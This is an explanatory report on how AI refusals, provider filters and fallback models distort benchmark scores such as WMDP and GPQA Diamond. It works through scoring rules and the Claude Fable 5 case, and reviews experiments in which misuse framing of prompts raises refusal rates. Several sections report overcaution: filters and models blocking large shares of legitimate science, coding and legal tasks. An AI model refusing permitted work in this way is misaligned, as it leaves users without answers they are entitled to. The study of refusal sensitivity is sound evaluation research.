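# How prompt wording changes refusals, and what that does to benchmarks of AI knowledge

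## What does a knowledge benchmark measure when the model can decline to answer?

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to estimate what a language model knows. The published score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The method comes from school and professional examinations, and it rests on the same assumption that the test taker is trying to answer. Language models do not always try, because developers train them to decline requests that look dangerous. Many developers also run separate software that blocks such requests. When either safeguard acts during a test, the score falls, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether a safeguard intervened or the model did not know the answer. The problem is worst in biology, chemistry and computer security, where an exam question can look a lot like a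 request for help with an attack.

### Two benchmarks

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, asks directly about such subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous ones would help an attacker. The writers instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever reviewers flagged as sensitive. To test the proxy, they ran one small model on 122 withheld biology questions and found its accuracy close to its accuracy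 on the public ones, which is encouraging but limited evidence because it comes from a single model.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. GPT-4, which they included as an upper bound, scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. Blind guessing gives 25% in each subject.

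GPQA is a general test of graduate-level science, with 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65% on it, while skilled people from outside the field score 34% after more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark appeared. Graduate biology and chemistry share much of their vocabulary with the requests that safeguards target, so models may refuse to answer questions even on a general science test.

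### From question to score

A harmless item, invented for this example, might read, "Which stain do microbiologists use to sort bacteria into two large groups by their cell walls?" The options are (A) Gram, (B) Giemsa, (C) Congo red, and (D) India ink. The correct answer is A.

The evaluator's software combines the question, the options and any instructions into a prompt and sends it. If the model runs on a company's servers, a provider filter may block the prompt before the model processes it. Some providers then fall back to another, usually weaker, model. If the prompt reaches the intended model, that model may answer, decline, or do some of both, and an output filter may still block the reply. Finally, a grader (a text-matching rule, a second model or a person) marks whatever comes back, most often as just "right" or "wrong".

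Scoring often hides whether a model answered incorrectly or declined to answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. If the correct answer is A, this method gives zero to both "C" and a refusal. Evaluators who want to know which one occurred have to record it separately, and distinguish between different kinds of non-answer.

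| What comes back | How it arises | Bearing on the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Provider block | A filter stops the prompt or the reply | None |
| Refusal | The model declines on grounds of safety or policy | Little or none |
| Abstention | The model declines because it is unsure or does not know | Some evidence that the knowledge is weak or absent |
| Mixed reply | The model uses the language of refusal but also attempts an answer | Depends on the attempt |
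| Unusable output | The reply breaks off or ignores the required format | None until the evaluator repeats the run |
| Fallback answer | A different model replies | Evidence about the other model |

Papers do not use "refusal" and "abstention" consistently. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) sorts responses into correct, incorrect and refused, but it studies models that decline for lack of knowledge, which this report calls abstention. Methods for detecting refusals are also imprecise. For security tasks, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a refusal when a reply without any action matches a list of phrases about apology, inability or policy, or when the provider returns a content-filter flag. It describes the phrase matching as a heuristic, and a list that includes statements of inability could easily pick up abstentions too. Some replies contain both refusal language and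 a real attempt to answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives each response one main label and separately marks whether it is mixed in this way.

Some empty records are the result of malformed output rather than refusals. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) made 11,528 calls to eight models and classified every response before scoring any. One model, Hermes, gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of the scored calls, and most of the rest was malformed output.

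WMDP's original procedure avoids nearly all of this. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, without asking for a written reply, so the model had no way to refuse. The multiple-choice format also reduces refusals when the model does write a reply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models that almost never refuse WMDP items in multiple-choice form often refuse the same items as open questions.

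### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has N items, of which the model attempts n and gets c right. If every non-answer counts as wrong, the score is c/N, and simple algebra splits it in two:

c/N = (n/N) × (c/n)

The score equals the share of items answered multiplied by the accuracy on those items. Only the accuracy relates to knowledge. The share answered depends on the model's willingness to answer (the probability that it attempts an item, whatever it knows) and on any blocking by the provider.

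Two models that know very different amounts can get the same score on a four-choice test of 100 items. Model A would get 90% right if it answered everything, but it refuses 40 items at random and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Model B answers all 100 and also gets 54 right, so both score 54%. The gap in knowledge is even larger than the gap between 90% and 54%, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses evenly among the four choices whenever it does not know the answer, its accuracy on the full test is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of items it knows. That makes k about 87% for model A and 39% for model B.

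If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores zero, below the 25% that random guessing would average on four-option questions.

There is still a case for counting refusals as wrong. The medical exam benchmark *JMed48k* (2026) marks refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs incorrect because a licensing exam measures correct answers, and the model has not given one in any of these cases. This also means every model is scored on the same 12,484 items. The alternative is to report accuracy among answered items next to the raw score, as *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) does for an Anthropic model whose refusals had lowered its raw results.

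Accuracy among answered items has its own weakness, which the example hides by assuming that refusals are random. An evaluator sees only that model A gave 54 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 40 refusals. Its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 54%, if it would have got all 40 refused items wrong, to 94%, if it would have got them all right. The 90% estimate is right only if the refused items are no harder for the model than the others, and there is little reason to expect that. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which put survey questions about values to language models, warns researchers not to treat refusals as a random subset of missing data. On a test like WMDP, the refused items may well be the most specialised ones, and the model may know less about those. If so, dropping the refusals overstates the model's accuracy. Statisticians call such answers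 "missing not at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

### What a response is evidence of

Whether 54% is the wrong number for model A depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. It is a fine estimate of how often a user would get a correct answer from model A, but it is far too low as an estimate of what the model knows. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main reference work for human testing, attaches validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself.

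AERA, APA and NCME call this contamination construct-irrelevant variance, meaning the part of a score that comes from processes outside the test's purpose. What counts as irrelevant depends on the test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models decline the right requests. Models are meant to refuse 398 of its 542 biology prompts when a general user sends them, and to answer the other 144. The same refusal that BioTIER is designed to measure would add construct-irrelevant variance to a WMDP score.

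*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five sources of evidence for validity in this sense: the content of the test, the processes by which test-takers respond, the internal structure of the responses, their relation to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. Refusals bear most directly on response processes. For people, this evidence concerns whether test-takers are doing what the interpretation of the score assumes. In *Validity evidence based on response processes*, Padilla and Benítez (2014) describe an adult education test in Massachusetts whose developers wanted to interpret the scores as proficiency in mathematics and reading. They therefore had to address rival explanations, such as that people were guessing without reading the items, were not seriously engaged, or ran out of time. The developers measured response times and were largely able to reject these explanations.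 For a language model, the obvious rival explanation of a low score is that it declined to answer, and evaluators can check this with a log of refusals, much as the developers used response times.

Item-response validity is the degree to which the recorded response to an item reflects the trait the item is meant to measure. Suppose a four-option question about the Gram stain has the correct answer A. A model that knows the answer always picks A, while one that doesn't guesses evenly. A correct answer is then four times as likely from the first model as from the second (1 against 0.25), so it is decent evidence of knowledge, and a wrong answer rules knowledge out. If the wording of the question makes both models refuse 40% of the time, a refusal is equally likely from either model and so gives no evidence about which one knows the answer. Scoring the refusal as wrong would nevertheless treat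 it as proof of ignorance.

Real refusals may not be neutral. A model that knows more about a dangerous subject might recognise it more readily and refuse more often. A refusal would then be slight evidence of knowledge, but the rule treats it as evidence against. Repeating the question does not resolve this, because a model that refuses the same item a hundred times out of a hundred is perfectly reliable but reveals no more about whether it knows the answer than it did the first time.

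### Three ways to change a prompt

An evaluator can alter three parts of a prompt, and studies of refusal go wrong when they run them together.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model declines to answer it. For example, the item about bacteria could begin "Which stain would a person planning to hurt others use", with the rest unchanged. The answer would still be Gram. Misuse framing is wording like this, which suggests a harmful purpose without changing the fact being asked for. The two versions of the question are called a matched pair because they differ only in the framing.

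The answer format also affects the score. If the evaluator removes the four options and asks the model to name the stain, the chance of a lucky guess drops from 25% to almost nothing, so the score can fall even though the model knows and refuses as much as before.

The instructions around a question can also vary. For example, a sentence before the question may allow the model to reply "I don't know". Adding that sentence is likely to first affect how often the model declines to answer, and it may replace wrong guesses with non-answers even though the question is the same.

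An evaluator who rewords a question and removes its answer options at the same time cannot tell which change moved the score. Changing only the wording still complicates the analysis. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' output, points out that rewording can change whether a model answers at all, so anyone who scores only the answered items is using a sample that the rewording helped select. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right in plain wording, then refuses 40 under misuse framing and gets 54 of the remaining 60 right. Its accuracy on answered items rises from 80% to 90%, not because it has learned anything but because it refused most of the items it had been getting wrong.

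Totals can also mislead, because two prompts may each lead a model to refuse 20% of items, but different ones. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* therefore also counts how many items change labels when the prompt changes.

### Who relies on the scores

Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks influence which improvements to a model count as useful and where research goes next. Safety researchers use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. The Center for AI Safety hopes WMDP will inform policymakers as well as developers. Marshall and colleagues say that most leading developers also run private biosecurity evaluations, and that duties under the EU's AI Act are pushing them to formalize their risk analysis.

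Refusals can mislead some of these readers more than others. A safety team that takes a low score as a sign of ignorance may badly underestimate what attackers could learn from the model, because, as Li and colleagues observe, attackers can get around refusal training. The raw score is less likely to mislead a biologist choosing an AI assistant for her laboratory. An assistant that won't answer is no use to her even if it knows the answer, so a score that counts refusals as wrong is a fair guide to what she will get, as long as she words her questions roughly as the benchmark does.

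## How far can refusals move a published score?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an AI model whose provider filters blocked many science questions, including some from the benchmark GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, scored it on that benchmark in two ways. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when another model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every blocked question counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this change in scoring moved the model from second place on the leaderboard to 94th.

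The filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. Anthropic said at launch that it had set them cautiously, and that for now most biology and chemistry requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. This fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Most evaluators use the API, the interface for other software, where they get a refusal unless they have turned the fallback on.

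That refusal is easy to misread because it arrives as a normal response, often with no text, and with a field giving the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero. Evaluators can set the software to stop with an error instead, or to use a fallback model and record which model answered.

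### Working backwards from the two GPQA scores

The two scores are enough to estimate how many questions the filters blocked. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company tests models on the 198 questions with two kinds of prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that adds five worked examples. The scores are consistent with averaging the results from the two prompts, though Vals AI does not explicitly say it does this. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 93.18%, but 369 out of 396 does. The other score, 55.56%, matches 220 out of 396.

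Fable 5 gave 220 correct answers, or 110 per pass through the test. Opus 4.8 gave another 149, or about 75 per pass. The remaining 27 answers were wrong, and the scores do not show which model gave them. At the extremes, all 27 came from Fable 5 or all 27 came from Opus 4.8.

| Out of 396 answers | Fable 5 gave all 27 wrong answers | All 27 fell on blocked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 149 (38%) | 176 (44%) |
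| Answered by Fable 5 | 247 | 220 |
| Accuracy among answered items | 89% | 100% |
| Lowest possible accuracy on the whole test | 56% | 56% |
| Highest possible accuracy on the whole test | 93% | 100% |

On an average pass, then, the filters blocked between 75 and 88 of the 198 questions. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as it did when Vals AI tested it on its own (92.42%), the filters blocked about 161 of the 396, and Fable 5 got about 94% of the others right. This estimate is rough and could be off, because the blocked questions were not a random sample. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and Opus 4.8 may be better or worse at biology than at physics.

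The last two rows of the table are worst-case bounds on what Fable 5 would have scored if it had answered everything, the same kind of range as the 54% to 94% for model A. For a test of N items, of which the model gets c right and a filter blocks r, they are:

c/N ≤ accuracy on the whole test ≤ (c + r)/N

The distance between the bounds is r/N, the share of items blocked. A longer test with the same share of blocked items would leave that distance unchanged. Only evidence about the blocked items can reduce it.

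For Fable 5, the number of blocked questions is itself uncertain, so the full range runs from 56% to 100%. The bottom of the range is implausibly low for a four-choice test because it assumes the model would do worse than chance on the blocked questions. Guessing alone would get about a quarter of them right, for an expected accuracy of around 65%. The share of questions the model actually knows could still be lower than that. If all 27 wrong answers were Fable 5's own failed guesses, it probably also guessed about 9 correctly, which leaves 211 answers it knew, or 53%.

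Outside evidence points to the top of the range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 94.1% on the same 198 questions, averaged over five trials, for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic ran that test itself and may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested another model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant on such a short test.

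### Tests that barely moved

Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which combines results from several benchmarks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of crediting the fallback's correct answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts the model about 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index, so its lead did not depend on the fallback. The same post says that the fallback mainly affected GPQA, two other tests of academic knowledge (MMLU Pro and MMMU), and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets coding tasks on a command line. The index alone would not have revealed the problem with GPQA.

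Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, credited Fable 5 with the fallback's answers throughout. It recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Counting the fallback's answers as wrong could lower Fable 5's score by at most 9 points. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked questions as on the rest of the exam, the drop would be closer to 4 points, and Fable 5 would still lead. Fallbacks were rarer on everyday professional work, occurring on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, the company's test of such work.

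Agents' Last Exam is harder to interpret. The benchmark, co-led by a group at UC Berkeley according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, gives models long professional tasks with checkable outcomes. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished by itself, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5. The article gives a combined figure of 22.0%, but 65% of tasks at 22.8% and 35% at 17.6% would average 21.0%. A combined figure of 22.0% would require a fallback share of about 15%. Perhaps the 35% counts something other than whole tasks, or the evaluators weighted the tasks unequally. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead with either combined figure, but version 1.1 of the exam has only 122 tasks, so a lead of a point or two could be a difference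 of only a couple of tasks.

Even within cybersecurity, the share of blocked tasks ranged from 0% to 100%. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype*, a test by the software security company Endor Labs, found no safety refusals on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity filters block the core task. With the fallback on, any ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 would have been Opus 4.8's.

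### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and refusals remained common. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores under both rules, this time with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Test | Fallback answers credited | Fallback counted as failure | Tasks with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |
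| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | – |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | – |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | – |

Refusals lower the model's score on Harvey's benchmark by less than a point, but that is an eighth of its score. The benchmark tests legal work, which has no obvious connection with biology or hacking.

Vals AI published the number of fallbacks for SRE Bench, so Fable 5.1's accuracy on the tasks it answered can be calculated directly. It finished 67 of the 262 tasks without a fallback. Its score with fallbacks counted as failures was 10.69%, or 28 correct tasks, all among those 67. Its accuracy on answered tasks was therefore 42%, about four times that score and nearly twice the score with fallbacks credited. The worst-case bounds run from 11% to 85%, too wide to be of much use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where fallbacks were rare, they run only from 79%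 to 88%.

The 42% may overstate the model's ability. When fallback models took over the 195 blocked tasks, only 32 (16%) succeeded. Those tasks may have been harder, in which case Fable 5.1 would probably have done worse on them too. But the fallback models may also have been weaker, or have done worse because they took over work that was already under way.

Takeovers like that are common on long tasks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens (fragments of words) of output. According to Anthropic's guide, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A task with a fallback may therefore be partly Fable 5.1's work. Scoring the task as a failure ignores that part,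 and crediting Fable 5.1 with the result also credits it with the fallback model's work.

### Four ways to score a refusal

The scoring rules also use w, the number of items the model itself gets wrong, and f, the number of blocked items that a fallback gets right. If r also includes any items the model itself refuses, the total N is c + w + r.

| Rule | Formula | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
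| Refusals count as wrong | c/N | 55.56% |
| Refusals dropped | c/(c + w) | 89% to 100% |
| Fallback answers credited | (c + f)/N | 93.18% |
| Each error costs a point, refusals cost nothing | (c − w)/N | 49% to 56% |

A score that counts refusals as wrong answers estimates how often someone who uses the model without a fallback will get a correct answer. This scoring favours models with loose filters, even if the models are weak. On Vals AI's leaderboard of September 2026, a score of 55.56% would put Fable 5 just above a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 53.79%. That ranking is reasonable for a chemist whose software has no fallback, but it badly misrepresents the models' scientific knowledge.

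If refusals are dropped, the score measures accuracy only on the questions that the filters let through. This favours models that refuse questions they would have got wrong. In the extreme case, a model could answer one easy question and score 100%. Each model is also scored on a slightly different set of questions. Agents' Last Exam partly avoids this by comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the subjects where refusals are most common.

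Counting the fallback model's answers estimates what customers get when they have the fallback switched on. The score is then an average of the two models' accuracies, weighted by the share of questions blocked, so it favours companies with a strong second model. On GPQA Diamond, the fallback, Opus 4.8, scored 92.42% alone, three answers out of 396 behind the combined score, so Anthropic could have blocked every question and lost less than a percentage point.

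Some evaluators penalise errors more than non-answers, because a confident false answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a non-answer scores zero. A model with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 25% for a penalty of a third of a point. At the smaller penalty, blind guessing among four options gains nothing on average.

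This rule estimates how useful a model is to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. It favours models that abstain when they are unsure, which is reasonable, but a filter triggered by a question's subject causes refusals however sure the model is. With a one-point penalty, model A from the earlier example (54 right, 6 wrong, 40 refused) scores 48 instead of the 80 it would have scored by answering everything. A model that would get only 54 right if it answered everything loses much less from the same refusals, falling from 8 to about 5.

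Evaluators can also combine rules without making it obvious. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark measures knowledge and hallucination together. Fable 5 scored 40 on it, 7 points above the previous leader, but 9% of the questions went to Opus 4.8, so the score also includes Opus 4.8's knowledge and errors.

### The model or the product

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes between evaluators who wanted a "pure" measure of Fable 5 and those who wanted a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The argument for the practical measure is that a score without Fable 5's filters describes a model the public cannot use. Anthropic took this view in its system card, where Fable 5's results include fallback answers. It also argued at the launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than a refusal.

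Measuring the model alone makes most sense when the question is what it knows, or what someone who got past the filters could learn from it. The product also changes over time. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with different safeguards, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported a score of 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than before. Anthropic tests Mythos 5 to show the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5 to show what the public gets, and its system card gives a GPQA Diamond score only for Mythos 5.

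Evaluators who choose the practical measure still have to decide which users' experience to measure. Anthropic's app applies the fallback automatically, so 93.18% is the better guide for people using it. For a developer who uses the API and leaves the fallback off, the better guide is 55.56%. Anthropic said that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, whereas they blocked around 40% of GPQA Diamond questions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. But most people don't spend their time asking graduate-level chemistry questions, so the benchmark clearly exaggerates how often a typical customer will run into the filters, though it may well understate how often a working biologist will.

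An evaluator can publish the four counts c, w, r and f without settling the argument first. Readers can then work out a score under any of these rules, along with the worst-case bounds. Vals AI published the number of fallbacks for two of Fable 5.1's benchmarks. The same number for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond would have narrowed the range of 89% to 100% to a single figure, although the bounds on the whole test would still have been about 40 points apart.

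## Does making a question sound like misuse raise the refusal rate?

The Fable 5 scores came from questions in their published wording, so they don't show whether the model would have refused more questions if the wording had sounded more sinister. In experiments that compare wordings directly, many of the models tested refuse more often when a request includes a suspicious purpose, motive or word. The increase ranges from a few percentage points to nearly 90, though some models' refusal rates barely change. Almost all of this evidence comes from requests for help with a task, and very little comes from exam questions with a known answer.

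### Matched pairs

To test a single cue, an evaluator gives the same model, under the same settings, two versions of a question that differ only in that cue. Both versions ask for the same fact, so a difference in refusals cannot be due to one having a more dangerous subject. A harmless, invented example could be "Which gas does yeast release as dough rises?" (carbon dioxide).

| Cue | Neutral version | Changed version |
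|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "I want to win a baking contest. Which gas…?" | "I want to wreck a baking contest. Which gas…?" |
| Requester's motive | "My neighbour won last year and I admire her. Which gas…?" | "My neighbour won last year and I resent her. Which gas…?" |
| Loaded vocabulary | "Which gas…? Calendar." | "Which gas…? Sabotage." |
| Type of request | "Which gas does yeast release as dough rises?" | "Is it acceptable to tell people which gas yeast releases as dough rises?" |

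In the purpose and motive rows, the two versions differ by only one verb. Comparing "I want to wreck a baking contest" with the bare question would be a weaker test, because a model might react to any added personal detail. The neutral version in the vocabulary row needs a stray word for the same reason. Changing the type of request causes a bigger problem, because the correct answer changes from "carbon dioxide" to "yes" and the evaluator can't mark both versions with the same answer key.

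Contrast prompts in refusal research go back to XSTest, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as a set of structurally paired safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest tests for over-refusal, so the two prompts in a pair ask for different things, and a good model should treat them differently. The same is true of the prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which used GPT-4o mini to generate candidate pairs from shared templates and kept the 384 pairs that passed rule-based and language-model checks. Each prompt was then given a control by making the smallest edit that would remove the reason to refuse, such as swapping a sensitive target for an ordinary one. A test of misuse framing has to keep the target the same and edit the text around it, but shared templates, minimal edits and a check on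 the result are just as useful there.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 pairs, once each, with these results:

| | Misuse version refused | Misuse version answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version refused | 10 | 5 |
| Neutral version answered | 50 | 135 |

The model refuses 15 of the neutral versions (7.5%) and 60 of the misuse versions (30%). McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, shows whether chance could explain the rise. It leaves out the 145 pairs in which both versions had the same outcome, because they carry no information about which wording draws more refusals. If the wording made no difference, the other 55 pairs would split like coin tosses, with about 27.5 on each side and a standard deviation of √55/2, or about 3.7. The actual count of 50 is about 6.1 standard deviations too high. Squaring that distance gives the test statistic,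 where b is the number of pairs refused only in the misuse version and c the number refused only in the neutral one:

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (50 − 5)²/55 = 36.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 36.8 or more about once in a billion experiments. The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the evaluator also reports the rise in the refusal rate, which is 22.5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 29.

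One run of each version is not enough to explain the 5 odd pairs. The misuse wording may have made the model more willing to answer those items, or its replies may just vary from run to run. If a model refuses an item 30% of the time in either wording, a single run of each version will give different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). McNemar's test allows for this because these chance differences are equally likely in either direction, but the evaluator still cannot tell which items are sensitive to the wording.

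Repeating each version gives every item two refusal rates. If the model refuses the neutral version in 2 runs out of 10 and the misuse version in 7, the effect for that item is 0.5. The overall effect is the average over all n items, where mᵢ and uᵢ are the refusal rates of item i in its misuse and neutral versions:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − uᵢ)

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, analyses repeated runs with an average of this form and gets the confidence interval by redrawing the items at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Redrawing whole items is important because ten runs of one item are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Jordan also notes that precision depends on the number of items and much less on the number of repeats, since most of the variation in the effect is real variation between items. Roughly,

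standard error ≈ √[(V + W/R)/n]

where V is the variance of the true effect across items, W is the random variance of a single run of the pair, and R is the number of repeats. With plausible values (V = 0.09 and W = 0.40), 200 items run once each give a standard error of 4.9 points. Ten repeats reduce it to 2.5 points, but spending the same calls on 2,000 different items would reduce it to 1.6. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so anyone using it has to settle for repeats.

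The prompts must also leave room for the refusal rate to rise or fall. According to Jordan, the classic over-refusal suites are now close to saturated, so they may reveal little more about current models.

### Stated purpose

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) comes closest to a matched test of stated purpose. Kanke asked four models to answer 80 claims with a rhetorical fallacy, such as changing the subject or attacking the speaker, and ran every prompt five times. Some prompts made the request plainly. Others added a sentence before the same request, either "I'm running a political campaign" or an open statement that the user intended to manipulate people. In two more prompts, Kanke asked for a deflection without naming any fallacy, once neutrally and once for political use. Two other language models judged the replies without being shown which model or prompt had produced them, and agreed on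 98.9% of the refusal labels.

| Request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy named, no purpose given | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fallacy named, political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Fallacy named, intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Fallacy not named, neutral | 67.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Fallacy not named, political | 72.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

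When the prompt names the fallacy, mentioning a campaign raises refusals by an average of 29 points across the four models. But the rise is 67 points for GPT-5.5, 48 for Claude and practically nothing for the other two, so an evaluator who tested only Grok would conclude that the stated purpose has no effect.

Claude refused more often when the user mentioned a campaign than when the user announced an intention to manipulate, so refusals don't simply follow how bad the purpose sounds. The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. The political version added 48 points to Claude's refusal rate when the prompt named a fallacy. It added less than 5 when the prompt didn't name one, partly because Claude already refused two thirds of the neutral versions of those requests.

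Kanke cautions that the framings as a group vary the model's role, the output format and the target as well as the user's intent, and interprets the results as sensitivity to the request's overall structure. The campaign sentence isolates intent better than most of the others. But all of these prompts ask a model to write something misleading, and a stated use for misleading text is a fairly good reason to refuse to write it. Stating a purpose when asking for a textbook fact might have less effect, because the fact is equally harmless or harmful whoever asks for it.

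### Motive, concealed facts and type of request

In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) changed one feature at a time in requests from *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of 270 research scenarios. Each scenario has one legitimate request and four requests for help with misconduct, which differ in how openly they present the violation. Models refuse the more open versions more often. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's own runs, eight models refused 85% of the most open versions and 33% of the least open.

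Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the same models, in separate conversations, whether the least open requests involved misconduct, and the models answered yes for 91% of them. Wording can therefore change how a model responds to a request even when the model can identify the problem, although these separate answers do not prove that the model detected the problem while handling the original request.

The four levels of openness differ in several ways at once. To isolate individual features, Meguimtsop and Acuna picked 50 misconduct prompts for each of four features and had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite them to change only that feature. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked 40 of the 200 rewrites. Another model checked the remaining 160 and passed the 116 in which the intended feature had changed and the other important ones had not. The same eight models answered the original and the rewritten prompts.

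| Change to the prompt | Prompts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for help with it | 32 | 52% | 88% | +36 (29.7 to 42.2) |
| States the facts that the text would hide or misrepresent | 32 | 49% | 65% | +16 (10.6 to 21.9) |
| States the requester's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% | +8 (3.5 to 12.2) |
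| Gives the goal as improving the document instead of misleading others | 13 | 44.2% | 41% | −3 (−9.6 to 5.8) |

The 36-point rise is the least relevant to a knowledge benchmark because it comes from changing the task. As Meguimtsop and Acuna point out, the rewritten prompt asks the model to evaluate an action instead of performing it. A model that replies "No, that would be misconduct" has answered the new question completely. But the judges had to decide whether a reply refused the request or gave meaningful help with misconduct, and they may well have counted a reply like that as a refusal. Some of the rise could therefore come from direct answers to the new question.

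Stating the motive is much closer to misuse framing, and it raised refusals by 8 points. The original prompts gave no motive, so part of the rise could come from the extra sentence. Unlike the other changes, the change of goal replaced a bad purpose with a respectable one. If the opposite change had an equal and opposite effect, stating an aim to mislead would add about 3 points, but with only 13 prompts, the interval includes no effect. DeflectBench found far larger effects of purpose in two of its models. The difference may come from the models or the task. It may also come from the baseline, because even the version with the respectable goal in the misconduct experiment still asked for help with misconduct.

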